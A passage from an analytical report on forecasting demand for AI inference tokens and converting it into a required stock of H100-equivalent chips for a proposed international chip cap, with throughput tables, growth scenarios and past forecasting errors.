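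The estimate covers only software engineers, and its inputs are from spring 2026 or earlier. If 80% of engineers used AI daily by the end of the year, the range would rise to between 280 million and 7 billion a second. Use per engineer has probably risen too, at least among the heaviest users. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, so their use is a poor guide to what other companies would buy.

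Exponential View's 30 quadrillion tokens a month comes to nearly 12 billion a second. About 1.3 billion of these would be output tokens if there were 8 input tokens for each output token, or about 450 million if there were 25. Both figures fall within Epoch's range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence that the estimates agree.

### Slower revenue growth in late 2026

Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed by autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2 securities filing. That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%.

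Anthropic's slower growth rate of 47% a quarter is still fast, and would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year. OpenAI's flat revenue is a more serious sign, but it doesn't show that token use stopped growing, because revenue also depends on the average price per token, which fell. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models. After an 80% cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many of that model's tokens to earn the same revenue from it.

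Exponential View estimates that the average API price fell from about $17 per million tokens to about $2 in eighteen months, which means it fell to roughly a quarter of its level each year. If prices kept falling at that pace, token use would roughly quadruple each year even if revenue stayed flat. Subscriptions make revenue an even weaker guide to token use, since a subscriber who starts using agents can use many more tokens for the same monthly fee. Google's AI search summaries also use tokens, but searchers pay nothing for them.

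Spending can also grow faster than token use. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. But Citadel Securities (2026) describes the same index as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. If so, the doubling may mean that buyers had moved to more expensive models, and we can't clearly infer from it how many tokens they bought. The index was falling again by June, which Citadel Securities thinks may reflect a shift back to cheaper models.

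So the revenue figures are weak evidence that token growth slowed, and better evidence that customers had become careful about cost. Fortune's September article describes some companies encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible in the spring, before a summer of cost discipline. Some of the spring's growth may therefore have come from use that companies would not keep paying for.

### Price, shortage and the mix of tokens

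A forecast of demand means little without a price. Exponential View estimates that every 10% cut in price brings 12% to 18% more tokens, which economists call a price elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8. Written as a formula, with *ε* for the elasticity:

tokens wanted ∝ price^(−*ε*)

Halving the price of inference multiplies demand for tokens by 2.3 to 3.5, and doubling it cuts demand by 56% to 71%. If a cap doubled the price, a stock that was far too small at the old price might therefore be sufficient. So the parties have to choose a price before they can calculate the required stock. That choice is partly political, because a lower price requires a larger stock and so a larger cap.

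The elasticity range of 1.2 to 1.8 is probably too high. Models improved a great deal while prices fell, and people would have used the better models more even at the old prices. According to The Business Engineer, Google's growth from 9.7 to 480 trillion tokens a month came with a 97% fall in price. That works out to an elasticity of 1.1 if price explains all of the growth, but some of it came from adding AI to Google Search, which had little to do with what users paid. Forecasters also can't apply the range to very large price changes. Fang Lei, chairman of the Chinese computing company DataCanvas, told Xinhua that if the current trend continues, token costs could fall to a thousandth of their present level within three years. Under the range, use would then grow by a factor of 4,000 to 250,000.

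Token counts from 2026 also come from a market that was short of chips. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said "we continue to be supply constrained". Goldman Sachs had said in May that the shortage would probably last another 12 to 18 months. When a provider's chips are fully used, its token count measures their capacity and leaves out the requests it turned away or priced out. Google's API volume grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Li had found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by the same factor in the year to mid-2026. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure covers a single company's APIs and the other covers all AI chips, but it is roughly what one would expect if chip supply determined how fast usage grew.

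Xinhua reports that China's computing facilities ran at 71.4% of capacity. This national average may include many older or badly placed chips that few customers want, so it doesn't rule out a shortage of the best ones.

Raw counts also add together tokens that need very different amounts of computing. A token from a small model can need a tenth as much computing as one from a large model, or less. Suppose people use 1 quadrillion tokens a month, all from a large model, and a year later use 10 quadrillion a month, with 8 quadrillion coming from a small model that needs a tenth as much computing per token. The computing needed has grown only 2.8-fold, although token use has grown tenfold.

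China's AI computing capacity grew 177%, or 2.8-fold, in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua, while its reported token use grew 17-fold. Reported tokens per unit of capacity therefore rose about sixfold. Smaller models, better software, fuller data centers, more stored context and a broader count of tokens could all have contributed. A forecast that assumed China's need for chips would grow in line with its token use would have been about six times too high after one year.

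Buyers elsewhere have also switched models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, the combined token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in a year. OpenRouter's customers compare models more than most buyers do, so the three companies' share of the whole market has probably fallen less.

The mix of input and output tokens also matters. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month are about 1.2 billion a second. If its models process eight input tokens for every output token, as Epoch AI assumed, about 130 million of those are output tokens. At the 25 to 1 ratio typical of coding agents, it would be 46 million. Exponential View finds that total tokens grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, but output tokens grew only about 30-fold. Output tokens are a better measure of what users receive, but output counts exclude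 the extra work of reading longer contexts. A forecast therefore needs both numbers, which the available data rarely give separately.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Most published forecasts of token use come from banks and industry analysts. The official Chinese figures count past use and don't project it.

Goldman Sachs makes the most explicit forecast. It expects monthly token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year, to 120 quadrillion. It expects daily queries to language models to grow by 40% a year, to 11 billion in 2030. In its forecast, only 12% of knowledge workers use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040, because businesses have to test agents and fit them into existing rules and systems.

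Almost all of the forecast depends on the assumptions about agents. Eleven billion queries a day at 3,390 tokens each, the figure for a conversation about code, would total less than 1% of 120 quadrillion tokens a month. If 37% of knowledge workers used agents in 2030 instead of 2040, the business part of the forecast would triple.

Goldman's starting point also looks too low. Its forecast of a 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030 implies about 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. But Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion in May, and China's lower official figure for March comes to another 4.2 quadrillion. Goldman may count fewer kinds of use. But if its total is meant to cover the same tokens as Exponential View's 30 quadrillion, the world would reach the 2030 forecast by mid-2027 if use quadruples each year, and by early 2027 if it grows tenfold each year.

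A second problem with the 2.2-fold annual growth in tokens is that Goldman also says the cost of computing a token is falling by 60% to 70% a year. Together, these rates imply that the total cost of producing tokens would shrink by 12% to 34% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the shortage Goldman expects, or with the growth in developers' spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although this includes training. Unless the fall in costs slows, 2.2 looks too low for the next year or two.

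TechRadar forecasts in a headline that AI costs will grow fivefold for 2028, but the fivefold figure that its article attributes to Gartner compares an agent with a basic chatbot, so it isn't a growth rate that can be used to size a cap. Epoch AI gives no forecast for a particular year in its article. It uses counts from Google and Exponential View that are growing about tenfold a year, warns that both are imperfect proxies, and concludes that demand is probably growing faster than the supply of computing.

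### Growth of four and ten times a year

The running example assumes that token use after the end of 2026 grows fourfold a year in the low case and tenfold a year in the high case.

The low case is better supported. Google's API volume grew 4.6-fold in a year at a fairly steady quarterly pace, and its total across all services grew at a rate of about fourfold a year after July 2025. Anthropic's slower third-quarter revenue growth also annualizes to more than fourfold, although revenue is only a rough guide to tokens. The main weakness of this evidence is that these companies were short of chips, so demand at the same prices may have been growing faster. Growth could also fall below the low case, toward Goldman's 2.2 times a year, if customers keep cutting costs or agents turn out to be less useful outside software.

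The high case rests on larger growth figures but weaker data. Exponential View's 14-fold growth and China's 17-fold growth both exceed tenfold, but both are raw counts that mix small models with large ones. The Chinese figure may also partly reflect a change in what officials counted, and both series end by mid-2026, when companies were starting to limit their spending. The best argument for the high case is that use rises quickly where cost is not much of an obstacle. Google's developers used six times as many tokens in May as in March, and other companies could follow if prices keep falling.

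After one year, the high case is 2.5 times the low one. After two years, token use reaches 100 times its starting level in the high case and 16 times in the low case, and after three years it reaches 1,000 times and 64 times. If the world used 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, three years at the low rate would bring it to about 8 million tokens a day per person, enough for four of the 40-step agent tasks. Three years at the high rate would bring it to about 60 such tasks per person per day. Agents would then have to do a lot of work that no person had individually requested, so growth of ten times a year is plausible for a year or two but much less so for three.

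## Turning a demand forecast into a number of chips

A forecast in tokens has to become a number of H100-equivalents before anyone can compare it with a cap. The conversion is short:

required stock = peak tokens per second / (tokens per second per H100e × utilization) + chips for other permitted uses + spares

Peak tokens per second is demand in the busiest hour. Dividing a monthly total by 2.6 million seconds gives the average, and the peak is some multiple of that. Tokens per second per H100e is the rate at full load for a stated model, context length and reply speed. Utilization is the share of that rate a whole fleet can reach in the busiest hour, when some machines have failed, some are in the wrong region, and some belong to customers who aren't using them. Utilization excludes idle time at night because the peak already accounts for it. Counting it in both places could easily double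 the estimated number of chips.

Other permitted uses include training and research that the agreement allows, and the recommender systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Spares replace failed chips. In the running example, the spares term also has to include chips waiting to be installed.

### How chips read prompts and write answers

The rate per H100e is the hardest term to estimate. Epoch AI estimated it in May 2026 for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for each token. The leading US companies don't publish their models' designs, so an open model has to stand in for theirs. Epoch assumed the model runs on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 or GB300 chips and that a typical user sends 8,000 tokens of input and gets 1,000 back.

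The rack first processes the prompt. It handles all 8,000 tokens together, so it fetches the parameters from memory only once, and computing speed is the limit. Each token takes 64 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, plus more to compare it with earlier tokens. At its rated speed, a GB200 rack needs about 1 millisecond of computing per user.

The rack then writes the answer, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of this step. The rack has to fetch all the parameters again for each new token, and they take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. It can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 0.87 milliseconds and a 1,000-token answer takes about 870 milliseconds. A hundred users can share those passes, because once the rack has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to everyone's next token. Each extra user adds only about half a millisecond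 to the answer's total time for reading that user's stored context, and another half for computing.

So operators serve users in batches. They can also start on the next prompts while the memory is busy with the current answers, which means that a batch of *B* users takes whichever of these is longer:

computing time = 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
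|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 ms | 667,000 | 380 |

Memory limits speed up to 869 users, and adding another user barely slows the others. Beyond that, computing power is the limit, and more users only slow everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of input, this switch happens at 130 users because long prompts need much more computing.

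Real racks are much slower than this. Epoch calibrated its model using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each token took an extra 5 milliseconds. The 30% is low partly because it includes the time chips spend passing data to each other, which the model doesn't represent separately. The estimate also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Calibration lowers the estimated output of a GB200 rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000.

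### What context length does to the answer

Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated what all 3.4 million could produce at three context lengths. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), and the GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed, so the chips equal roughly 8.6 million H100e.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Output tokens per second per H100e | Input and output tokens per second, all chips |
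|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,300 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 700 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 58 | 65 billion |

Context length alone changes the number of output tokens per chip 40-fold, so the same forecast of output tokens could call for 1 million H100e or 40 million. Total tokens processed per chip, in the last column, fall by a factor of only 2.8. A factor of about 14 therefore comes from processing more input tokens per output token, and the remaining 2.8 comes from the extra work of handling a long context. Misjudging context length causes a smaller error when a forecast gives total input and output tokens than when it gives only output tokens, though a factor of 2.8 is still large.

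For agents, the 40-fold figure is probably too pessimistic. Epoch treated each request as a single exchange, so it assumed that chips process every input token from scratch. An agent's operator can instead reuse stored calculations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's benchmark of recorded coding sessions. In one test with 384 sessions running at once, the chips' own memory held the calculations for 91% of the input, and the server's ordinary memory held those for another 1.4%. The median request in these recordings has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. If the operator has stored the calculations for 92% of that input, about 11,000 tokens remain to process, close to Epoch's shortest case.

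But storing the context takes memory. In the same series of tests, servers with an older chip and less memory found only 73% of the input stored on the chips, while handling about half as many sessions. They fetched most of the rest from ordinary memory, which is slower. When memory runs out altogether, the chips have to process the input again, and the computing required rises back toward Epoch's figure. Agents therefore need less computing than their token counts suggest, but they need a lot of memory.

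### A check against measured speeds

Epoch's shortest case also looks too optimistic, at least for users who want quick replies. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* reports 9,455 tokens a second per GB200 when each user receives 62 tokens a second, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The per-chip figure evidently includes input tokens. The test had about 1,229 simultaneous users, who would together receive about 76,000 output tokens a second, or 1,050 per chip in a rack of 72. Adding the eight input tokens processed for each output token brings the total to about 9,500 per chip.

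Epoch's calibrated estimate for a rack is about 5,600 output tokens a second per chip, more than five times the measured rate. Per H100-equivalent, Epoch's figure is about 2,200 output tokens a second and the measured rate is about 415. Part of the gap arises because Epoch assumes each user gets only 35 tokens a second, which allows larger batches. Epoch also says its largest calibration runs were substantially smaller than a full rack, so its headline figures extrapolate beyond the data.

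Both figures are for recent chips. Epoch's 3.4 million were about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and older chips can do far worse on large models. On Kimi K3, a newer 2.8-trillion-parameter model, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* finds that a GB300 delivers 112 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user gets 212 tokens a second. After adjusting for peak speed, the GB300 still delivers about 44 times as many per H100e. This is an extreme case, because the model barely runs at that speed on the older chip, and Quilici and colleagues point out that engineers haven't put much work into tuning it for that generation. In practice, operators would give old chips smaller models or slower jobs. Still, no single rate holds for the whole stock, and the average depends on which chips do which work.

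### What the other chips are doing

Most AI chips don't serve the most capable ("frontier") models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. They add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e then in operation.

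Those 6.1 million also did research and training. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget for 2025 on research and training, and the other three haven't published a split. If all five divided it equally, the world's operating chips at the end of 2025 break down like this:

| Use | Million H100e | Share of 16 million |
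|---|---|---|
| Serving the five developers' models | 3 | 19% |
| Research and training at the five developers | 3 | 19% |
| Everything else | 10 | 62% |

Roughly four fifths of the world's AI computing went to uses other than serving frontier models, or about three quarters on the lower estimate of 12 million H100e in operation. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could raise the first row by as much as 5% of the world total.

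"Everything else" covers several uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves some Gemini users but also rents chips to other companies. Meta uses about half of its chips for recommender systems. By Epoch's median estimates, Google and Meta together ran about 1.6 million H100e for recommenders and other internal work outside their AI labs, about a tenth of the world total. The rest of this category goes to smaller developers, to open models that anyone can run, and to models for images, video, biology and robotics. Some of these chips also serve tokens, so a forecast of all tokens worldwide already covers part of the third row.

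This split is a year old, and the largest developers' share has probably grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of operating computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch expected each to roughly quadruple its computing in 2026. If they did, and the operating stock grew from 16 million to 40 million, their combined share is now about 29%.

An agreement would also change how chips are split among uses. If it stopped most frontier research and training, it would free as much as a fifth of the operating chips for other work. Recommender systems would still need their chips, so a cap that left them out would be too low from the start.

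### A full conversion

The running example has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which 40 million are in operation. Suppose the world then uses 60 quadrillion tokens a month, the lower of the two earlier projections for that date. That is about 23 billion tokens a second. With 25 input tokens for each output token, models process 22 billion input tokens and generate 0.88 billion output tokens a second.

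Reading and writing need separate rates. Suppose one H100e can read 10,000 new tokens a second or write 600, for a model about the size of Kimi K2.6. These are round numbers, but at 8 tokens in for each token out they give about 405 output tokens a second, close to the 415 that SemiAnalysis measured. Suppose also that operators have already stored 80% of the input, less than in the agent tests because chat and search reuse less. That leaves 4.4 billion new input tokens a second. (Stored input counts as free here, which is a little generous.)

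- Reading takes 4.4 billion / 10,000 = 0.44 million H100e.
- Writing takes 0.88 billion / 600 = 1.47 million H100e.
- Together they take 1.9 million H100e at average demand and full load.
- If the busiest hour has twice the average demand, and the fleet reaches 60% of its full rate, they take 1.9 × 2 / 0.6 = 6.4 million H100e.

The other terms bring the required stock to about 38 million H100e. Scaling last year's split up to 40 million operating chips would put 25 million in the "everything else" row, and removing those that serve tokens might leave 20 million for recommenders, cloud customers and permitted research. Spares at 5% of the operating stock add 2 million, and chips awaiting installation add 10 million.

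Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of how firm that number is.

| Assumption | Million H100e serving tokens | Required stock, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.4 | 38 |
| Demand spread almost evenly over the day (peak 1.2 times the average) | 3.8 | 36 |
| Busiest hour 3 times the average | 9.5 | 42 |
| No stored context | 12 | 44 |
| Each token needs 3 times as much computing | 19 | 51 |
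| Users promised about 100 tokens a second instead of about 60 | 39 | 71 |

Speed makes the biggest difference to the number of chips. A faster reply requires a smaller batch, so fewer users share each pass through the parameters. In SemiAnalysis's Kimi test, a GB200 delivered 9,455 tokens a second when each user received 62 tokens a second, 1,548 when each received 99, and 837 when each received 136. Throughput fell less steeply on recorded agent sessions with another model. SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* reports that the GB200's throughput fell from 14,234 tokens a second to 5,081 as the speed per user rose from 135 to 240. Not everyone needs fast replies, and an agent that works overnight can wait, so the last row of the table overstates what a sensible operator would need. Still, the parties can't judge whether a cap is large enough until they specify how fast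 the service should be.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate because no two models differ only in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* shows it processing 82,770 tokens a second per GB300, mostly stored input, with each user getting 103 a second. Kimi K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters, but SemiAnalysis measured only 11,604 tokens a second, about a seventh as many, at a similar speed per user. Much of that gap must come from the models' designs and how well engineers had tuned the software. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models. If so, the base case is too low for the best models, though the small models that handle searches and simple questions lower the average.

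There seems to be no public figure for daily peaks in demand. They clearly matter, since Anthropic has cut quotas at busy hours and given users incentives to work at other times. Peaks would be less of a problem for a worldwide fleet of chips than for a national one, because evening in Asia is morning in America. But that helps only if countries let their users' requests run on chips abroad, and an agreement that arose from mutual suspicion may not encourage them to do so.

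### Efficiency as a single number

One change moved the required stock from 38 to 71 million, and several would move it much further. It seems better to start from what the present stock is doing and estimate only how the requirement will change. The running example therefore assumes that permitted uses need all 50 million H100e when the cap takes effect. The conversion gives some support for this, since it produced roughly similar figures of 38 million in the base case and 51 million with models that need more compute. Chips freed from frontier training also wouldn't stay idle for long if providers were turning customers away.

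From there, only two growth rates matter:

yearly growth in required stock = yearly growth in tokens / yearly growth in efficiency

Efficiency here means the work that one H100e, the counted unit, can do, so buying more chips doesn't raise it. It rises when newer chips have more memory and faster links, software improves, operators store more context, or a smaller model can do a job that used to need a larger one.

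That last point is easy to get wrong because published trends often combine growth in the number of chips with gains in capacity per chip. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4 times a year, and compares this with demand that grows about tenfold. Dividing 10 by 3.4 shows how fast demand is outgrowing supply. It doesn't show how fast the required stock grows, because most of the 3.4 comes from new chips, which a cap would limit. The stock tripled in 2025, so Epoch's model implies that capacity per H100e grows by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

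Li's estimate of 1.8 times a year for agent work is probably the best figure for hardware, but it leaves out software gains, some of which are reported to be very large. According to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026), SemiAnalysis's tests showed throughput per chip doubling at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. DataCenterNews reports Nvidia's claim that software made the GB200 up to five times better at fast replies in four months.

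Compounding gains like these over several years would be a mistake, because engineers find the big improvements soon after a new chip or a new kind of work appears, and then the easy ones run out. Some gains also make the service worse for users. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output by 141% on one model but also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

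Smaller models could matter more than either hardware or software. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also uses the price of a given benchmark score as a proxy for efficiency, and estimates the trend from historical prices. But these price trends overstate how much efficiency gains reduce the number of chips needed. Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware, and, most importantly, people don't keep buying last year's level of performance. A programmer whose old model becomes 50 times cheaper usually switches to a newer one, which may cost as much as the old one did.

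Actual use gives a lower figure. Exponential View's token count grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e handled about 5.4 times as many tokens. Even this probably overstates the gain in efficiency, because stored context inflated the count and chips may have moved from training to serving.

Values between 2.5 and 4 seem reasonable for the running example. If hardware contributes a factor of 1.8 a year, software and smaller models must together contribute a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and someone could reasonably argue for 2 or 5.

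### Three growth cases

Combining these values with the two token forecasts gives the cases that the running example uses from here on.

| Token growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Growth in required stock per year | After 1 year (million H100e) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | about 1.3 times | 67 | 89 | 119 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 2.5 times | 125 | 313 | 781 |
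| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |

A cap of 100 million H100e, which corresponds to the headroom of 2 in the first example, would last more than two years in the low case, about nine months in the middle case and six months in the high case. The third-year figures in the lower two rows deserve less weight because tenfold growth seems unlikely to continue for that long.

The middle case is close to the recent growth in the world's computing capacity. In the high case, demand would outgrow chip production even without a cap, so limited production would cause some of the shortage.

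High token growth and high efficiency growth tend to go together, because people use more tokens when tokens are cheaper. That makes the middle case more plausible than the high one. The high case would require people to give AI ten times as much work each year while larger models and longer contexts offset much of the efficiency gained from better chips and software. Something like that may have happened in the spring of 2026, when agents spread quickly and chips were scarce.

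Each of the three cases applies a single growth rate to the whole stock, including the chips that run recommenders and other work. This is simple but may be too generous. If half of the 50 million chips served tokens and that half grew 2.5-fold a year while the other half stayed constant, the required stock after two years would be 181 million, not 313 million.

The cap itself, however, would slow efficiency gains and so increase the number of chips needed. In the earlier example, agent capacity rose by only about a third in the first year with a frozen stock, compared with 1.8-fold in a fast-growing one. If software and smaller models still improved efficiency 1.7-fold, total efficiency would grow about 2.2-fold instead of 3-fold. With tokens growing fourfold, the required stock would then grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. A cap based on the efficiency gains of a growing market could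 therefore be too small, because the cap stops the market from growing.

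## Estimating how wrong the forecast may be

Under the three growth cases, the required stock after two years ranges from 89 million to 800 million H100e. Whichever forecast the parties adopt, they also need to know how far demand could end up from it. The simplest measure is the ratio of outcome to forecast, which is 2 if demand is twice the forecast and 0.5 if it is half.

### How an error in the growth rate compounds

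In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October, it estimated growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The two figures are comparable because both describe the amount of computing sold each quarter, as Emberson explains for the first figure in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. They differ mainly because the first includes the surge of 2023.

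Both estimates are reasonable descriptions of the past, but they lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 50 million H100e:

| Years ahead | Growth of 3.3 times a year (million H100e) | Growth of 2.5 times a year (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 125 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 545 | 313 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1,797 | 781 | 2.3 |

An error in the starting count behaves differently, because it stays the same size. If the count is 15% too low, the forecast is 15% too low in every later year. So the starting count matters a lot for a one-year forecast, but the growth rate matters much more after three years:

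ratio after *t* years = starting error × (error in yearly growth)^*t*

Even the 2.5 growth figure may not last. Epoch sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Computing forecasts that were too high

In the late 1990s, telecom executives and US officials often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Traffic had grown roughly that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who collected figures from network operators, found that growth then slowed to about a doubling each year. A forecast based on the faster rate would have been six times too high after one year and nearly 40 times too high after two. Telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than they could use, and many failed as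 the market collapsed from 2001 on.

Traffic was still doubling every year. The mistake was to treat a brief burst of growth as a trend, and it would be easy to repeat with tokens. China's reported token use grew 3.6-fold between March and June 2026. At that rate, it would grow more than 160-fold in a year.

Forecasts of data-center electricity use were too high because data centers became more efficient. Their electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led to speculation that US data centers would pass 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year before 2020. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Data center growth in the United States*, estimated that use had instead leveled off at about 70 billion, or 0.7 times that figure. Demand for computing kept growing, but operators packed more work onto each server, idle servers drew less power, and much of the work moved to large cloud data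 centers, which waste less electricity.

Shehabi and colleagues also modeled how many servers the same 2020 workload would need at different levels of efficiency. It would need 35.4 million servers with 2010 practices, 18.3 million with the improvements they expected, and 10.2 million with the best available practices. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the workload perfectly and still been wrong about the number of servers by a factor of nearly two.

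Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) tested similar claims for the whole world in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. Several widely cited analyses held that data centers' electricity use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Koomey (2020), a co-author, reports in the blog post *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that electricity use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, while the number of virtual machines rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Energy use per virtual machine fell by about 20% a year. A forecast that scaled electricity with the number of virtual machines would have been about 1.25 times the actual figure after one year, 1.6 times after two and twice after three.

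However, researchers still disagree about how much energy data centers used. *How much energy do data centers use?* draws on a review of 258 estimates, which found only two research groups' global models credible. Their estimates for 2020 were 196 and 400 terawatt-hours. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the claims that Masanet and colleagues rejected were less wrong than they look. Similarly, if the parties to a chip cap never agree on how to measure the required stock, they might be unable to show that a forecast had failed.

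### Computing forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of AI spending, by contrast, have been too low. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), analysts' average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by about 20% that year, but they raised it by more than 50% both times. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives totals of $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025. On those figures, spending was about 1.3 times the forecast in 2024 and 1.4 times in 2025.

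Analysts knew about these misses when they made their forecasts for 2026, but the forecasts were still too low. In December 2025 the average forecast was $527 billion. Goldman Sachs thought spending could be up to $200 billion higher, judging by earlier investment booms. By the following August, as Barron's reported in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), the companies had spent $330 billion in six months and analysts expected another $469 billion by the end of the year. The total of $799 billion is 1.5 times the December forecast and also exceeds Goldman's higher figure.

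*The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo's analysts instead looked at sales by TSMC, which manufactures most AI chips. Those sales pointed to 49% growth in AI capital spending in 2026, while other analysts expected 34%. By Vanguard's figures, spending will have grown by 87%. Sales further up the supply chain were therefore a better guide than the average forecast, but the estimate based on them was still 38 percentage points below Vanguard's figure.

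Two-year forecasts did worse. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Barton, apparently writing in the autumn of 2025, put the average forecast for 2026 at about $518 billion, 65% more than analysts had expected at the start of the year. That implies an earlier forecast of about $314 billion, and the likely outcome is 2.5 times that. Kindig (2026), in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, found a similar gap between the companies' own plans for 2026 and analysts' first estimates.

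The research firm Dell'Oro's forecast for spending on all data centers was also too low. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in 2025 the firm expected spending to reach $1 trillion a year by 2029, but a year later it expected spending to reach that level in 2026. If the earlier forecast assumed steady growth, it implied about $630 billion for 2026. If spending grows 50% from the 2025 total of $726 billion, it will reach about $1,090 billion in 2026, or 1.7 times the amount implied by the earlier forecast.

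Forecasts of chip demand can fail within months. In May 2023, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $7.2 billion for the quarter ending in July. Nvidia reported $13.5 billion, because cloud companies had rushed to order chips after ChatGPT's success.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Outcome / forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, mid-2023 | One quarter | 1.9 |
| Cloud companies' spending in 2024 | One year | 1.3 |
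| Cloud companies' spending in 2025 | One year | 1.4 |
| Cloud companies' spending in 2026 | One year | 1.5 |
| All data-center spending in 2026 | Two years | 1.7 |
| Cloud companies' spending in 2026 | Two years | 2.5 |

The analysts mostly expected growth to slow to a more normal rate, while the competing companies kept raising their spending plans. In July, Alphabet raised the top of its planned spending range for 2026 from $190 billion to $205 billion.

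These ratios probably overstate how wrong the analysts were about chips, because part of the extra money paid for higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) mentions that rising equipment costs are adding to budgets. On the other hand, capital spending should be easier to forecast than demand for inference, since a handful of companies decide it and announce their plans in advance.

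It is also risky to assume that the next forecast will again be too low. In *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026), Thoelcke reports that analysts had started to trim their forecasts by November, although companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years.

### What happened to caps set from forecasts

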